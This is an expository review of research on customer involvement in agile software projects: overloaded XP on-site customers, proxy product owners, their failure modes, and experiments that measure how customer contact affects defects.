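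*Programmers are from Mars, Customers are from Venus*, by Martin, Noble and Biddle, describes customers who worked very long hours. A customer at RavenCorp reported always having worked at least 70 or 80 hours a week and not minding. The customer at KiwiCorp said the project had been "my life for about a year" and had probably needed "about three of me". On most projects the main customer was clearly overloaded, and many burned out or left the organisation once the project was over. When one left, the organisation lost the person who knew best what the software was for.

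Organisations often underestimated how much time the customer's job would take. At TernCorp, one department's representative expected to spend half her time on the project, so her department gave the other half of her work to colleagues. The project soon needed her full-time, but she had no opportunity to renegotiate. She worked longer hours and still failed to meet all her commitments to the organisation. But other researchers measured a project where assisting the team took only 21 percent of the customer's effort.

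Martin's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, reports that, despite the workload, the teams agreed that the on-site customer was a drastic improvement on document-centred approaches. A KiwiCorp customer loved the method and wanted to use it again. An EagleCorp customer explained that people used to comment on a document and find out that somebody had made a mistake only when the product came out. With XP, he said, he could draw on the intelligence of all the developers while he was still defining the product.

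Martin concluded that the practice was achieving excellent results but appeared to be unsustainable, which made it a great risk to XP projects. Her evidence for the excellent results is weaker than her evidence that the practice was unsustainable, which came from customers describing their own long hours. The teams judged the results by comparing XP with their memories of other projects, and Martin had no matching group that worked from documents.

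### Ten roles behind one job title

On all eleven projects, Martin and colleagues found a team doing the job of the on-site customer, whom early readers of Beck had often taken to be a single person. Everyone could still name the one person, or sometimes the pair, who officially held the job. The researchers divided the work into ten roles.

| Role | Work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | Gets users and other stakeholders to agree on what to build, and speaks for them to the programmers | The official customer |
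| Diplomat | Represents one department, country or technical speciality | A member of that group |
| Super-secretary | Organises and tracks the stories, and stands in for the negotiator | An experienced colleague with another job on the team |
| Customer coach | Helps the others learn their roles and cope with them | At SwiftCorp, a former developer, about three days a week |
| Geek interpreter | Helps the customer understand programmers and talk to them | A trusted programmer, analyst, tester or manager, never officially |
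| Political advisor | Knows whose support the project needs and which rules it can break | Often a senior executive |
| Technical liaison | Deals with related projects and with specialists in areas such as security | At SwiftCorp, the project manager and a coach |
| Acceptance tester | Tests the software from the customer's point of view | Usually a full-time specialist |
| User interface designer | Designs how people will use the software | A specialist, or someone with another role |
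| Technical writer | Writes the user guides | A specialist, usually part-time |

The researchers drew the boundaries between these ten roles themselves, and their earlier guide listed only nine. One person can play several roles, and several people can share one, so the list is more useful as an account of where a customer's time goes than as a count of the people a project needs.

Customers spend much of that time on work other than clarification and acceptance. The KiwiCorp customer spent about half of it on technical integration, because nobody was acting as technical liaison. If similar work took half the support manager's time in the queueing model, her average delay at one arrival an hour would rise from 30 minutes to two hours. A programmer waiting for her would see that answers had become slow, but not why.

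Customers spend some of the remaining time negotiating rather than deciding. Martin and colleagues report that large groups of people usually had to negotiate what to build on these projects, whereas Beck seemed to them to suggest that the customer simply knows. The negotiator at EagleCorp, a product manager, had to satisfy senior executives, sales, marketing, operational support and the chief technical designer, as well as existing and potential buyers. Whenever new information changed the plan, he had to get their agreement again. A question that takes a minute to ask can therefore take days to answer if the customer has to put it to several other busy people, and the simple queueing model leaves out the wait for those people.

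Negotiators included analysts, developers, project managers and, at KiwiCorp, a librarian with no background in IT. All of them knew the subject well, knew whom to ask and stayed decisive under intense pressure. They didn't have to be users themselves. A SwiftCorp programmer described a business analyst as a great customer, with huge knowledge of the domain and real determination. Few had full formal responsibility for the project, which usually lay with a more senior sponsor, but they chose to take responsibility for reaching an agreement.

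Diplomats supplied the knowledge a negotiator lacked. They belonged to the groups they represented, but still had to consult their colleagues and put their own preferences aside. Some worked with the programmers full-time, while others dealt only with the negotiator. At EagleCorp, most of the programmers had never met a member of the council that represented the product's buyers.

A representative's authority could matter as much as the time he had. One manager chose a junior member of the operations department for the group steering her project because he was available. He lacked the authority to make the necessary decisions, and his department vetoed the launch at the meeting to approve it. The team had delivered useful software much faster than anyone first expected, but people in the organisation remembered only that it was a month late. Turner and Boehm warned against choosing a representative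 without authority when they included it among their five criteria for the role.

The super-secretary did the paperwork, but programmers also went to her with questions when the negotiator was away. At SparrowCorp, programmers who thought they had finished a story would ask her whether she agreed, so she was doing a kind of acceptance without holding the customer's job. An OwlCorp customer said that a colleague in the super-secretary role knew the business so well that she could probably have done the customer's job. Super-secretaries always had other duties, so relieving the customer could overload them. One had recently left her project after taking on too much, and the team began to notice how much she had been doing only after she left.

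In the first edition of his book, Beck recommended lending programmers to the customer to help with testing. Martin and colleagues thought this gave the programmers a conflict of loyalties and left the customer without a trained tester. Almost all the large projects they saw had a separate acceptance tester. Martin and colleagues insisted that this person belong to the customer's team, because otherwise the tests would again reflect what the programmers cared about.

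### Eight practices that eased the load

Martin, Biddle and Noble described eight practices from the same research in *XP Customer Practices*. Two of them, customer pairing and the customer's apprentice, give the customer more help with the work itself.

In customer pairing, two people do the customer's job together. At OwlCorp, two users of the future system spent almost all their time as a pair and rarely made a decision alone. One of them said it would have been too hard to be the only business person among 10 or 15 technical people. They checked each other's understanding of meetings and supported each other in difficult decisions. SparrowCorp's two business analysts instead divided the regions that would use the system, about six each, and met to agree on what to tell the programmers.

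Two customers who discuss every question spend twice as many person-hours on each decision, so they may get through the queue of questions no faster than one, though their decisions may be better and the work is less lonely. Two customers who divide the questions can answer up to twice as many, but may contradict each other. In their earlier guide, Martin and colleagues reported that pairs sometimes gave programmers different directions, and that some programmers played the two off against each other to get the decision they preferred. They still recommended pairing, because they thought a burnt-out customer would do far more damage.

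A customer's apprentice is a programmer who works for the customer for a cycle or two. SwiftCorp's programmers were frustrated because their customer gave them stories with too little detail, and sometimes too few stories to fill a cycle. One of them offered to help, thinking the work might be easy. He found that writing a story meant tracking down the people in the business who wanted something and getting them to explain it. He came back with more respect for the customer, and relations between the customer and the programmers improved greatly. An apprentice also takes on some of the customer's work. Another author described a government project where two programmers spent a couple of cycles helping business experts whose specifications had fallen behind.

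The programmer holiday instead reduces the demands on the customer. The programmers spend a whole cycle on technical tasks that need no new stories. Martin and colleagues described a project that, after two and a half months, had released one version and nearly finished a second, but the customers didn't know what the important third version should contain. The programmers spent a cycle repairing the code and researching new tools while the customers worked out what they wanted. Technical tasks rarely need clarification, so the project lost less time than it would have if the programmers had waited.

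The evidence for this practice is weaker than its place on the list suggests. The researchers wrote that they had faced the problem on the project themselves and that findings from their own study inspired the solution. The practice is therefore partly their own experiment rather than something they found teams already doing.

Other practices teach programmers more, so they need to ask less or can make better suggestions. In the "programmer on-site" practice, programmers visit users at work. An EagleCorp programmer regretted that engineers received lists of features but never saw how people would use them. A business analyst who sat with a social worker during a review of a death realised that the social worker's daily job might matter more than helping with the software. A customer who moves into the programmers' room can lose touch with colleagues and start to see things as the programmers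 do, and visits avoid this risk.

However, proximity alone was not enough. RavenCorp had a full-time user representative on site, but a scientist there still felt that the developers didn't grasp why the product mattered. A visit doesn't make a programmer a qualified substitute either. Martin and colleagues warned that programmers with a little knowledge of the users' world may start to believe they know best. A visit may therefore improve a programmer's guesses but also make the programmer too confident in them.

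A roadshow demonstrates working software to users and other stakeholders outside the team. EagleCorp's advisory group of buyers met about four times a year, usually twice in person for several days and twice online for two hours. The buyers showed how they used the product and described their problems, then commented on the new features and the plans for the next period. The product manager could hear their opinions directly instead of representing them from memory. But programmers may need answers the same day, so a roadshow held four times a year supplements the customer's daily work but can't replace it.

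On one project, programmers and customers each thought the weekly demonstrations inside the team were for the other group, and neither found them useful. The team had started them to deal with technical problems early in the project and had never reconsidered them. Regular meetings to look at results are therefore weak evidence that anyone is really accepting the work.

The remaining three practices concern preparation and planning. A customer boot camp teaches new customers how XP works and what their job involves. An OwlCorp customer left it understanding only "bits and pieces" and learned the rest by doing the job. A "big picture up-front" is a short period of planning before programming begins. TernCorp's representatives and some of the project team spent 14 days on theirs. SparrowCorp, with a budget of $12 million, first sought agreement from every country that would use the system,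 because its project manager saw no point in building something nobody would adopt. These conversations settle some of the questions that many later ones depend on. In an earlier guide, however, the researchers advised limiting them to two to four weeks so that a team doesn't return to specifying everything in advance.

Re-calibration means revising the plan regularly as the team learns how fast it works. The earlier guide reported that on every project in the study, the team discovered after about three months that it could not deliver everything it had promised. Programmers tended to see finding out early as an advantage, since the business could still remove features. Customers often felt betrayed, sometimes more than on traditional projects. At OwlCorp, a senior manager said that her side had set priorities in a quick and dirty way and that the team had then held her side to them. During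 such a crisis, development typically stopped while the customer renegotiated the scope and budget with the rest of the organisation. Planning for this can spread out the extra work, though it doesn't remove it.

Martin and colleagues presented these as practices of successful teams. They didn't measure customers' hours before and after a team adopted one, or check whether unsuccessful teams had used them too. The SwiftCorp story shows why an apprentice would help, but not how many hours an apprentice saves the customer, or whether those hours are worth more than the code the apprentice would otherwise have written.

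### When the customer does not take part

The customers in Martin's research were overloaded because they were deeply involved. In *The impact of inadequate customer collaboration on self-organizing Agile teams*, Hoda, Noble and Marshall (2011) also used grounded theory to study 30 agile practitioners from 16 software organisations in New Zealand and India over three years. By contrast, customers of these practitioners' teams were less involved than agile methods require, and this was one of the biggest challenges the teams faced.

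The teams had trouble gathering and clarifying requirements, and they lost productivity and business. The model of waiting and guessing would predict the first two problems, but it doesn't cover lost business because it measures only hours. When a company sells software, the people who fail to answer its questions may also decide whether to buy more.

Hoda and colleagues used the term "Agile Undercover" for the strategies that let teams keep practising agile methods when customers participated too little or ineffectively. Martin's projects include examples of people working around a missing decision. A customer on a large project calculated that her team would never get anything done if it waited for formal approval from every part of the business. She decided when to go ahead without it, with advice from her executive manager, and her organisation regarded the project as a success. At SparrowCorp,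 programmers took finished stories to the super-secretary when the customer was away.

Workarounds like these keep a project moving, but if a team produces regular releases without its customer, managers have little reason to suspect that nobody with authority has said what the business wants. The customer who skipped formal approval was advised by a senior executive who knew the people concerned and could judge the risk. A team without such an adviser would have to guess both what the business wants and whether anyone will object.

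Hoda's doctoral thesis, *Self-Organizing Agile Teams*, extended the research to 58 practitioners from 23 organisations in the same two countries. A self-organising team decides for itself how to divide and manage its work. Hoda identified informal roles and practices that help a team do this, but treated the level of customer involvement and support from senior management as two critical factors in the team's environment. On this view, a team can adapt to an absent customer but cannot make the customer more involved by organising itself better. The thesis is therefore meant for customers and senior managers as well as teams.

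Interviews are well suited to finding out how such problems arise. It would have been hard to tell from a project's records that a customer was slow because she was dealing with integration problems, or that programmers were choosing which of two customers to ask. But 16 or even 23 organisations are too few to show what proportion of customers are absent, and researchers who use grounded theory usually choose participants who can help develop the explanation, not a random sample of the industry. Practitioners' accounts also cannot establish how much productivity a team lost, since nobody knows what it would have achieved with a more attentive customer.

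Hoda's participants were also practitioners describing their customers, and a practitioner may not know why a customer fails to answer. Before one of SwiftCorp's programmers became an apprentice, they would probably have told an interviewer that their customer didn't provide enough detail or enough stories. That was true, but the customer was struggling with a job that the programmers hadn't realized was difficult. Martin and colleagues found many programmers who regarded the customer as a bottleneck without understanding why. Some of the customers whom Hoda's participants described as absent may also have been overloaded.

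An organisation should respond differently to absent and overloaded customers. A customer who doesn't see why the project needs him may take part once someone explains how his absence hurts it. But if a customer is already working 70 hours a week, she needs a lighter workload, and asking her to be more available will make her leave sooner.

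## Case studies of proxy product owners

### Why organisations appoint proxies

An overloaded customer can let somebody else answer some of the questions. On large projects there is often no alternative, because the person with the authority to decide has a company or a department to run. *How Product Owner Teams Scale Agile Methods to Large Distributed Enterprises* (Bass, 2014) draws on interviews with 46 people at eight international companies about projects with 12 to 1,000 members. The sponsor was usually a senior executive who didn't have time to work out requirements in detail or explain them to every team, so business analysts, product managers, project managers and programme managers did it.

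Distance was another reason. On 16 of the 19 projects that Bass lists, the product owner was in the United States, Britain or New Zealand, while most of the teams were offshore. Some developers in Delhi worked from 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. to share more office hours with clients in Europe. An engineer in California tried to join a team's daily meeting by telephone but could hardly follow five people talking around a speakerphone, so her colleagues called her separately. Companies therefore often sent a proxy to the client for one to three months at the start of a project to learn what was special about its requirements. A manager at one supplier described keeping five or six people at the client's site for every 70 offshore.

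A product with many teams has the same problem even without the distance. *Experiences in Scaling the Product Owner Role in Large-Scale Globally Distributed Scrum* (Paasivaara, Heikkilä and Lassenius, 2012) drew on 58 interviews from two projects with at least 20 Scrum teams each. One product owner could not work with all the teams, and the lessons included having a local representative at every site. *Communication Is a Scarce Resource!* (2022), a summary of discussions at a software engineering conference, says that a large project needs several people to do the product owner's work, which creates a tension between the Scrum Guide's rule against committees and the delegation it allows.

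Proxies also appear on smaller projects. According to *What is a "Proxy" Product Owner?*, business people with the money, the authority and the need for a product are usually too busy to write detailed requirements. The IT department supplies a proxy instead, often a project manager who has no obvious place in a Scrum team. Finding their own proxy was one way teams in Hoda's research coped when the customer was unavailable.

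### How the work is divided

Bass divided product ownership into nine functions. Three come from standard Scrum: the groom gathers requirements, the prioritiser puts them in order of value and the release master approves release plans. The other six coordinate people and teams. In *Tailoring Product Ownership in Large-Scale Agile*, Bass and Haxby (2018) developed the list further, using eight years of interviews with 93 practitioners from 21 organisations. They counted a project as large if at least 25 developers worked on it in more than three teams for more than nine months. They found eight activities beyond the standard work and listed the behaviours that experienced product owners and their managers valued or disliked in each.

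| Activity | Work | Helpful behaviour | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product sponsor | Sets the vision and negotiates the business case | Keeps to the main goals and attends important demonstrations | Relies on documents and hands difficult problems to others |
| Intermediary | Deals with stakeholders when the sponsor is unavailable | Understands agile methods and connects the right people | Interferes and wants to leave a personal mark on everything |
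| Release plan master | Coordinates the releases of several teams | Reduces dependencies and sets realistic workloads | Fails to balance customer needs, scope and technical debt |
| Communicator | Connects sites by video, telephone and messages | Chooses a channel that suits the audience | Sends everything by email |
| Traveller | Spends time at the client's or the developers' site | Makes time to meet people face to face | Relies on documents and email |
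| Technical architect | Coordinates technical design across teams | Is approachable and builds relationships | Stays in the background and thinks only about technology |
| Governor | Keeps the project within company standards | Attends key demonstrations | Concentrates on quality paperwork |
| Risk assessor | Lists risks and plans for them | Works inside the team and knows its goals | Concentrates on risk paperwork |

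Much of the harmful behaviour consists of replacing conversations with documents. Intermediaries were supposed to be easier to reach than the sponsor, but the better ones also invited the sponsor to key demonstrations and asked for feedback. The table lists what practitioners said they valued. Bass and Haxby did not compare the results of projects whose intermediaries behaved well with those of projects whose intermediaries interfered.

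Bass, Beecham and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of the Product Owner Role in Scrum*, compared nine large companies with Ocuco, a medium-sized Irish software company where they observed about 200 meetings of one team. The study covered 55 practitioners and found eight activities common to every company. These included acting as an intermediary and as a gatekeeper, who determines whether a feature is complete enough to go into a release. The Ocuco team had two product owners for five developers, so sharing the job is not limited to projects with hundreds of people. Most of the interviews at the nine large companies appear to be ones Bass had already used in 2014, so these studies are less independent than their totals suggest.

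In the terms used for the refund screen, the groom clarifies and the gatekeeper accepts or rejects. If different people do these jobs, a developer can follow the groom's answer exactly and still have the gatekeeper reject the result. Bass also separated functions that gather information and lead to decisions from functions that pass information on. The second group included the intermediary, the traveller and the communicator, who do most of what is usually called proxy work. A developer who asks one of them a question may therefore be asking someone whose job is to relay answers and who has no authority to decide them.

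### Who may decide what

Someone with the title of product owner can still be a proxy for some decisions. Unger-Windeler and Klünder (2018), in *On the Tasks and Characteristics of Product Owners*, surveyed ten product owners at Baker Hughes, an oil and gas services company that builds drilling tools. Nine of the ten described themselves as intermediaries between all the stakeholders. Most also prioritised the backlog, but only some managed releases, because the software had to fit the development plan for the whole drilling system. A separate team made the architectural decisions. These people acted as owners when choosing the next feature but were closer to proxies on release dates. The survey covered only ten people describing their own jobs at one company, so it can't show how common this is, but it suggests asking which decisions a representative can make rather than whether he or she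 is the "real" owner.

At a New Zealand insurance company, people disagreed about who would accept the finished work. Buchan, Bano and colleagues (2017), in *Alignment of Stakeholder Expectations about User Involvement in Agile Software Development*, interviewed 11 members of two teams. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how involved they expected the product owner and a subject expert to be in each of nine activities. Expectations of the product owner mostly matched, except on checking finished features. The developers, project managers and tester expected the product owner to be very involved in that checking. The product owner, who was also a manager and short of time, expected to do very little of it and thought the subject expert was better suited. The expert, a former user who had never done such a job, had no strong expectation, although the team had assumed that somebody had briefed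 him.

Each of them could therefore have left acceptance to the other, and Buchan and colleagues warned that this might delay the work. They also found that the business analysts expected less of the product owner than other team members did, and saw story writing largely as their own job. This could lead the team to rely too much on an analyst as a proxy whom nobody had appointed. The researchers described these as risks and didn't report that either had happened. They recommended a short meeting at the start to agree on who does what. The evidence for this is thin, but the meeting takes so little time that it is worth trying.

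Even a representative with full authority faces conflicting demands. In *The Multiplex Nature of the Customer Representative Role*, Maruping and Matook observe that the behaviours agile methods expect of a customer representative partly support and partly contradict each other. They conclude that the role is "multiplex", meaning that it takes several forms with different orientations, and that its holder has to manage the conflicts between them. For example, a representative at the shop might argue in the morning for a feature that the support clerks want, then tell the same clerks in the afternoon that it must wait so that the screen is ready on time. A proxy has to do both with less authority to settle the argument.

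### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy with no authority to decide is the easiest to recognise. One of Bass's interviewees, a project manager with over 30 years' experience, was customising software for a large British bank. The bank had client representatives, but he found their role ill-defined and said that no stakeholder made any real decisions. The bank's reports showed his projects as green or just turning amber, when he would have marked them all red. This was not an agile project, but agile teams described something similar. *Examining Customer Focus in IT Project Management* (Lohan, Conboy and Lang, 2011) covers seven Scrum teams at a financial company in Ireland and an oil and gas company in Norway. An Irish developer said that the team's proxy was helpful but often hesitated or promised to come back with an answer. The developer didn't think this could work in the long term. A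 reader commenting on *What is a "Proxy" Product Owner?* recalled having five proxies, none of whom could make a decision or reach anyone who could.

Outdated knowledge is harder to detect, since a proxy may be just as confident about last year's rules as about this year's. A traveller who spends three months with a client learns what the client wants in those months, but the project may last for years. The insurance company's subject expert was a former user, whose experience grew older every month. None of these studies measured how quickly such knowledge goes out of date. Lohan and colleagues did find a team whose initial requirements document, written by other people, bore little resemblance to the stories the team built. A proxy who had learned the job from that document would have been wrong about much of the product. A proxy may also have the wrong experience. In *Customer-Developer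 Links in Software Development* (Keil and Carmel, 1995), a manager described an intermediary who had helped to program an application for another part of the business and "didn't understand the complexities" of what the users were asking for.

A proxy can also have interests of its own. Bass and Haxby's intermediary, for example, wants to leave a mark on everything. Other interests have less to do with personality. At a company in Norway, the communications department spoke for the whole company on an intranet project. Such a department may care most about publishing news, while other employees mainly want to find a form. A proxy who works for the software supplier may prefer the answer that is easiest to build or that fits the contract. A proxy may also want to stay necessary. Keil and Carmel cite Jonathan Grudin, who observed that go-betweens often discourage direct contact between developers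 and users.

An answer can change as people relay it. In Norway, two Scrum masters and three team members worried that the product owner misunderstood the customer's requirements and filtered them before passing them on. This can happen without bad motives. Suppose a clerk explains a problem to the support manager, who tells an analyst, who tells an offshore proxy, who tells the developer. If each of the four handovers independently preserves 95 percent of the important details, only about 81 percent reach the developer.

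A proxy who lacks authority usually causes a visible delay. With the other three failures, the proxy can answer quickly and confidently, and the team may not learn that the answers were wrong until the real owner looks at the result.

### An answer in ten minutes

Suppose the shop appoints an analyst as proxy for its support manager. On the first morning of a two-week sprint, a developer asks whether a clerk can refund a large sum without a manager's approval. The analyst, who worked on the support desk two years ago, says yes within ten minutes. But the rule has changed since then, and the support manager rejects the refund screen at the demonstration on the last day. By then other features depend on the wrong answer, so correcting it takes 24 hours of work. The team releases the screen at the end of the next sprint, ten working days late.

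If the developer had waited a day for the support manager, the screen would have been at most one day late. The developer would have lost eight hours with nothing else to do, or perhaps two hours with other work to switch to. Waiting would clearly have been better in this case. But the analyst is usually right, and the shop has to choose a rule before it knows which answers are wrong. The table assumes the analyst is right 80 percent of the time and leaves out the ten minutes.

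| Rule | Average working time lost | Average delay to the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a day for the manager, with nothing else to do | 8 hours | 1 day |
| Wait a day for the manager, with other work to do | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Follow the analyst until the demonstration | 4.8 hours | 2 days |
| Follow the analyst, and have the manager check the answer next morning | 1.6 hours | 0.2 days |

The analyst saves working time only if the developer would otherwise be idle. If the developer has other work, the analyst would have to be correct about 92 percent of the time to do as well as waiting. In both cases, the screen is delayed longer on average with the analyst, because one mistake delays it by a whole sprint.

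The best rule in the table uses the same analyst, with the same error rate, but the manager sees each answer after one day instead of ten, so a mistake wastes no more than a day's work. This saves her less time than full delegation, because she still looks at every answer. She could also hold demonstrations more often. *Extending Agile Systems Development* (Lohan, 2012) reports that one of the Irish teams agreed with its customer to show its work every week instead of every four weeks.

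If an AI agent could correct the mistake in one hour instead of 24, trusting the analyst would waste only 12 minutes of work on average. But a mistake found at the demonstration would still make the screen ten days late.

### What proxies do well

Fast answers matter more on offshore projects than in this example, because a question that arrives after the client's office has closed waits until the next day. An architect at one of the companies Bass studied described a colleague at the customer's site who dealt with the customer directly and could answer the team's queries. Such a colleague works in the client's time zone and can ask several people about a problem in an afternoon, while the real owner may be available for an hour a week. Developers in Ireland also described some of the proxies there as very involved and very helpful.

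Proxies also translate between the business and the developers. Bass found that very few people could lead both the business and technical sides of a large project at executive level, and those who could were in great demand, so most product owner teams combined people who knew one side with people who knew the other. A senior customer who can say exactly how refunds should work may not know which details a developer needs. A good analyst asks the customer for those details before the developer gets stuck and has to ask.

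The strongest argument for a proxy is that users can disagree. A project manager in Norway did not let the team deal directly with customers, so that one person would represent the needs of the whole business rather than one part of it. At an internet company in Bass's research, the Asian, European and North American regions all sent requirements to product managers in California, who prioritized them. Without those managers, the developers would have had to choose between the regions themselves or build whatever they were asked for most recently.

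This argument supports having one person decide on priorities, but developers can still get information from other people, as they did on one Irish team. A proxy group with three or four years' experience of the customer represented 20 of the company's project management offices. As the developers got to know the actual customers, they found it more efficient to deal with them directly. They asked knowledgeable customers what a requirement meant, but any new or changed requirement had to go through the proxy group. Lohan and colleagues recommended the arrangement to other project managers. It depends on people recognising when a clarification has become a change, which is not always obvious. If a clerk explains that "refund" includes the delivery charge, the developer may think the clerk is defining a term, while the proxy may think the clerk is asking for a new feature.

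The team's long relationship with its customers also helped. A member told Lohan that the developers could often predict from experience alone what a particular customer would dislike. They had become fairly good proxies themselves, though they had the customer nearby to correct them.

### Should organisations avoid proxies altogether?

The best numerical evidence against relying on proxies dates from 1994, before Scrum became popular, when Keil and Carmel collected data on 31 projects at 17 companies. They counted the "links" through which customers and developers exchanged information, such as interviews, prototypes, user groups and support lines. A link was direct if the two sides dealt with each other, and indirect if they went through an intermediary or a substitute for the customer. At 14 companies, a manager described one relatively successful project and one relatively unsuccessful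 one. The more successful project had more links in 11 of the 14 pairs. On average, the more successful projects had 5.4 links and the less successful ones had 3.2. Ten of the 14 less successful projects had at most one direct link.

Managers also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each link had worked on their more successful projects. On projects that built software for a company's own use, intermediaries from the IT department averaged 2.8, interviews with users 3.5, and workshops with a trained facilitator 5.0. Email and bulletin boards averaged 2.5, which suggests that a bad channel can be worse than an intermediary. Each average comes from three to five projects.

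The managers chose the projects and decided what counted as success, and they already knew each project's outcome when they described it. A project that is going well may also attract more interest from customers, so the links may partly be a result of success. Keil and Carmel acknowledged that correlation does not imply causation. They advised managers to rely less on intermediaries and to replace them with direct links where possible. They also suggested having at least four links of any kind, with little further benefit beyond six or seven.

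Their results support giving developers some direct contact with customers, but not removing a proxy when no customer is available to take over, because the project would then lose one link without gaining a direct one. Twenty teams working on one product in several countries could not follow a rule against proxies anyway. Paasivaara and colleagues recommended more local representatives, frequent communication and clear priorities that everybody knows.

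*What is a "Proxy" Product Owner?* proposes a different way to do without proxies. The development team would refine the backlog, define its items and write the acceptance criteria, while the product owner would stay informed and make the most important decisions. This removes the middleman and one handover, but it also turns the developers into proxies who judge their own work, usually knowing less about the customer's needs than a good analyst does.

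## Experiments, measurements and surveys of customer involvement

If a customer who answers the telephone is as useful as one in the room, organisations can save much of the customer's valuable time. Interviews can't settle whether this is true, because people remember annoying delays but rarely know how many hours the customer spent on each task. Some researchers have therefore measured hours, defects and budget overruns, or compared teams with different access to their customers.

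### Present all week, busy for a fifth of it

Koskela and Abrahamsson (2004), in *On-site customer in an XP project*, measured how one customer spent his time during a controlled case study. He was with the team close to 100 percent of the time but spent only 21 percent of his work effort assisting it, or a little over eight hours of a 40-hour week. They still considered the role demanding because he had to be able to resolve issues quickly.

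The figure covers only one of three ways in which a project uses a customer's time, which may explain why it seems inconsistent with Martin's interviews, where some customers worked 70 hours a week or more. A customer has to be reachable when developers have questions, spend time answering them and looking at results, and sometimes settle matters with the rest of the organisation before he can answer. Koskela and Abrahamsson's customer was reachable nearly all week and spent about a day of it working with the team. Martin's customers also had to negotiate with the rest of their organisations.

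The project may explain some of the difference. It produced an intranet application for a single customer, who probably had fewer people to consult than a product manager with buyers in several countries. Because the figure comes from one project, 21 percent would be a poor basis for planning a customer's week elsewhere.

The other 79 percent of his effort was not necessarily wasted, even from the team's point of view. In the queueing model, someone who is busy 21 percent of the time takes about 25 minutes on average to deal with a question that needs 20 minutes of work. If he spent the rest of his week in meetings in another building, the team would need the same eight hours from him but wait much longer for them. An organisation that used the 21 percent figure to justify appointing a customer for one day a week would provide the right amount of effort, but the team would have to wait for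 answers on the other days. It would do better to let the customer do other work at a desk near the team, as long as that work can be interrupted.

### False confidence and usability

Koskela and Abrahamsson also warned that an on-site customer may create a false sense of confidence in the system. One possible reason is that a customer who watches a screen take shape over several weeks learns where everything is and stops noticing what is awkward, and the developers may take his lack of complaints as approval. At the shop, the support manager might accept a refund screen that a new clerk can't work out during a call.

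Jokela and Abrahamsson (2004), in *Usability assessment of an extreme programming project*, found that XP gives almost no attention to usability, apart from a few activities that amount to implicit evaluation, and that the team passes responsibility for it to the customer. They state in the subtitle that close cooperation with the customer does not equal good usability. They assessed the development process and did not test the software with users, so their result shows that nobody on the team had the job of making the software usable. That is a good reason to expect usability problems, but it doesn't prove that users had any.

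The customer in such a project may be collaborative, committed and always there, and still be unable to judge usability on behalf of other people. His acceptance shows that he can use the software. Someone has to watch a few of the clerks try it to find out whether they can, and more hours with the same customer would not show this as well. Jokela and Abrahamsson also thought that an XP team would be in trouble if an enlightened customer did set usability requirements, since XP gives the team little help in meeting them.

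### In the room or on the telephone

An experiment published in 2010 used an extended version of eXtreme89, an educational programming game, to compare six teams that had a customer on site with seven that could reach their customer's representative only by telephone or email. The two groups worked in parallel. The on-site customers substantially improved communication and the speed of production.

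Comparing teams that work in parallel on the same game is much fairer than comparing projects at different companies, which differ in many other ways. But a game leaves out most of what makes the real job difficult. Its customer has no department to run and no executives to persuade, and nobody has to use the software afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that developers work faster when they can immediately ask someone who knows the answer, but it can't show whether the gain is worth a customer's full-time presence, or what happens when the person in the room doesn't know the answer either.

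*Customer communication in distributed agile software development*, by Korkala, brings together several studies, including a comparison of four small real-world projects in Finland. Each project lasted about eight weeks and used the same agile method. Korkala and two colleagues measured what share of each team's tasks were defect fixes.

| Project | Contact with the customer | Defect-fixing tasks |
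|---|---|---|
| 1 | On site 80% of the time | 6.3% |
| 2 | Meetings at the start and end of each cycle, with a customer usually in the next room | 9.4% |
| 3 | The same meetings, though some were postponed, and otherwise email | 24.7% |
| 4 | On site for the first two weeks, then email and telephone from another city | 41.8% |

Project 1 is the one Koskela and Abrahamsson had studied, although they put the customer's presence at close to 100 percent. For an organisation with a busy customer, the most useful result in the table is the small gap between projects 1 and 2. A customer in the next room seems to have done nearly as well as one who sat with the team, even though the customer and team in project 2 usually communicated by email between meetings.

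Four projects are too few to separate the effect of customer contact from the effects of their other differences. Project 1 built an intranet application, while the others built software for mobile phones. Project 4 involved two teams that were allowed to communicate only through the customer, who had largely stopped communicating, so some of its defects may come from poor coordination between developers. The counts also include only defects that somebody noticed. If a present customer creates false confidence, some faults in project 1 may never have been recorded as tasks.

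Only the team on project 4 recorded how long its fixes took. Korkala and colleagues sorted the 1,950 minutes in the log by cause.

| Cause | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Features did not work as the customer required | 980 | 50% |
| Appearance was not what the customer wanted | 230 | 12% |
| Developers' own mistakes | 720 | 37% |
| Faults in the Java platform | 20 | 1% |

Few other studies separate errors caused by unclear requirements from technical mistakes that programmers could find themselves. In this log, 62 percent of the repair time was spent fixing cases where developers had built the wrong thing. Technical review might have caught the technical mistakes, but even a perfect reviewer could have approved most of the other errors, because the code did what the developers intended.

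The percentages are less precise than they look, because the researchers decided which defects a customer could have prevented, and they already suspected that poor communication was the cause. The log also seems incomplete. The team cancelled all remaining features and spent its last release entirely on defects, yet the log shows only 80 minutes of fixing for that release.

The emails from projects 3 and 4 suggest that a slow customer was only part of the problem. On project 4, the team sent the customer 46 reports, but only three contained questions, and the customer answered only one. On project 3, the team sent 18 daily emails and asked no questions. The developers usually didn't know that they had anything to ask, so a customer who replied to every question within the hour would not have corrected those misunderstandings.

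The reports also gave the customers little to react to. A typical report listed the stories and marked each as started or done. A customer who reads that the search feature is done can't tell whether it searches for the right things. The customers had chosen this arrangement, and one said that emails were enough. They stayed content while the number of defects grew, so a customer's satisfaction with the flow of information is weak evidence that acceptance is working.

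### A customer six time zones away

Email worked much better for a team in the Czech Republic whose customer was in the United States. *Conjectures of Informal Communication-Centric Practices Observed in a Distributed Software Development Team*, by Layman, Williams and colleagues, describes how the team used XP to build a simulator of telephone signalling equipment. The two sites were six time zones apart and shared only two working hours a day.

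For the first month, the project had no defined customer. Managers supplied high-level goals, and one early story required the simulator to recognise every command in a handbook. The developers had no acceptance tests, and the people standing in for the customer ignored the early releases. Then a member of the customer service department became the actual customer. He wanted the simulator for a training course, so he could say which parts of the equipment it had to imitate and which it could leave out. One of his stories required the simulator to report a particular failure every 30 seconds. Everyone involved agreed that the project improved drastically.

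At about the same time, the team began to use a mailing list that reached developers, managers and the customer. The developers collected questions during their day, the Americans answered them in the morning, and the developers had the answers when they returned to work. This decision delay of about one working day was long by XP standards, but the developers could count on it and plan other work in the meantime. When the customer was travelling, two proxies answered from the written course description. The description already specified much of what the customer wanted, which makes a proxy's job considerably easier.

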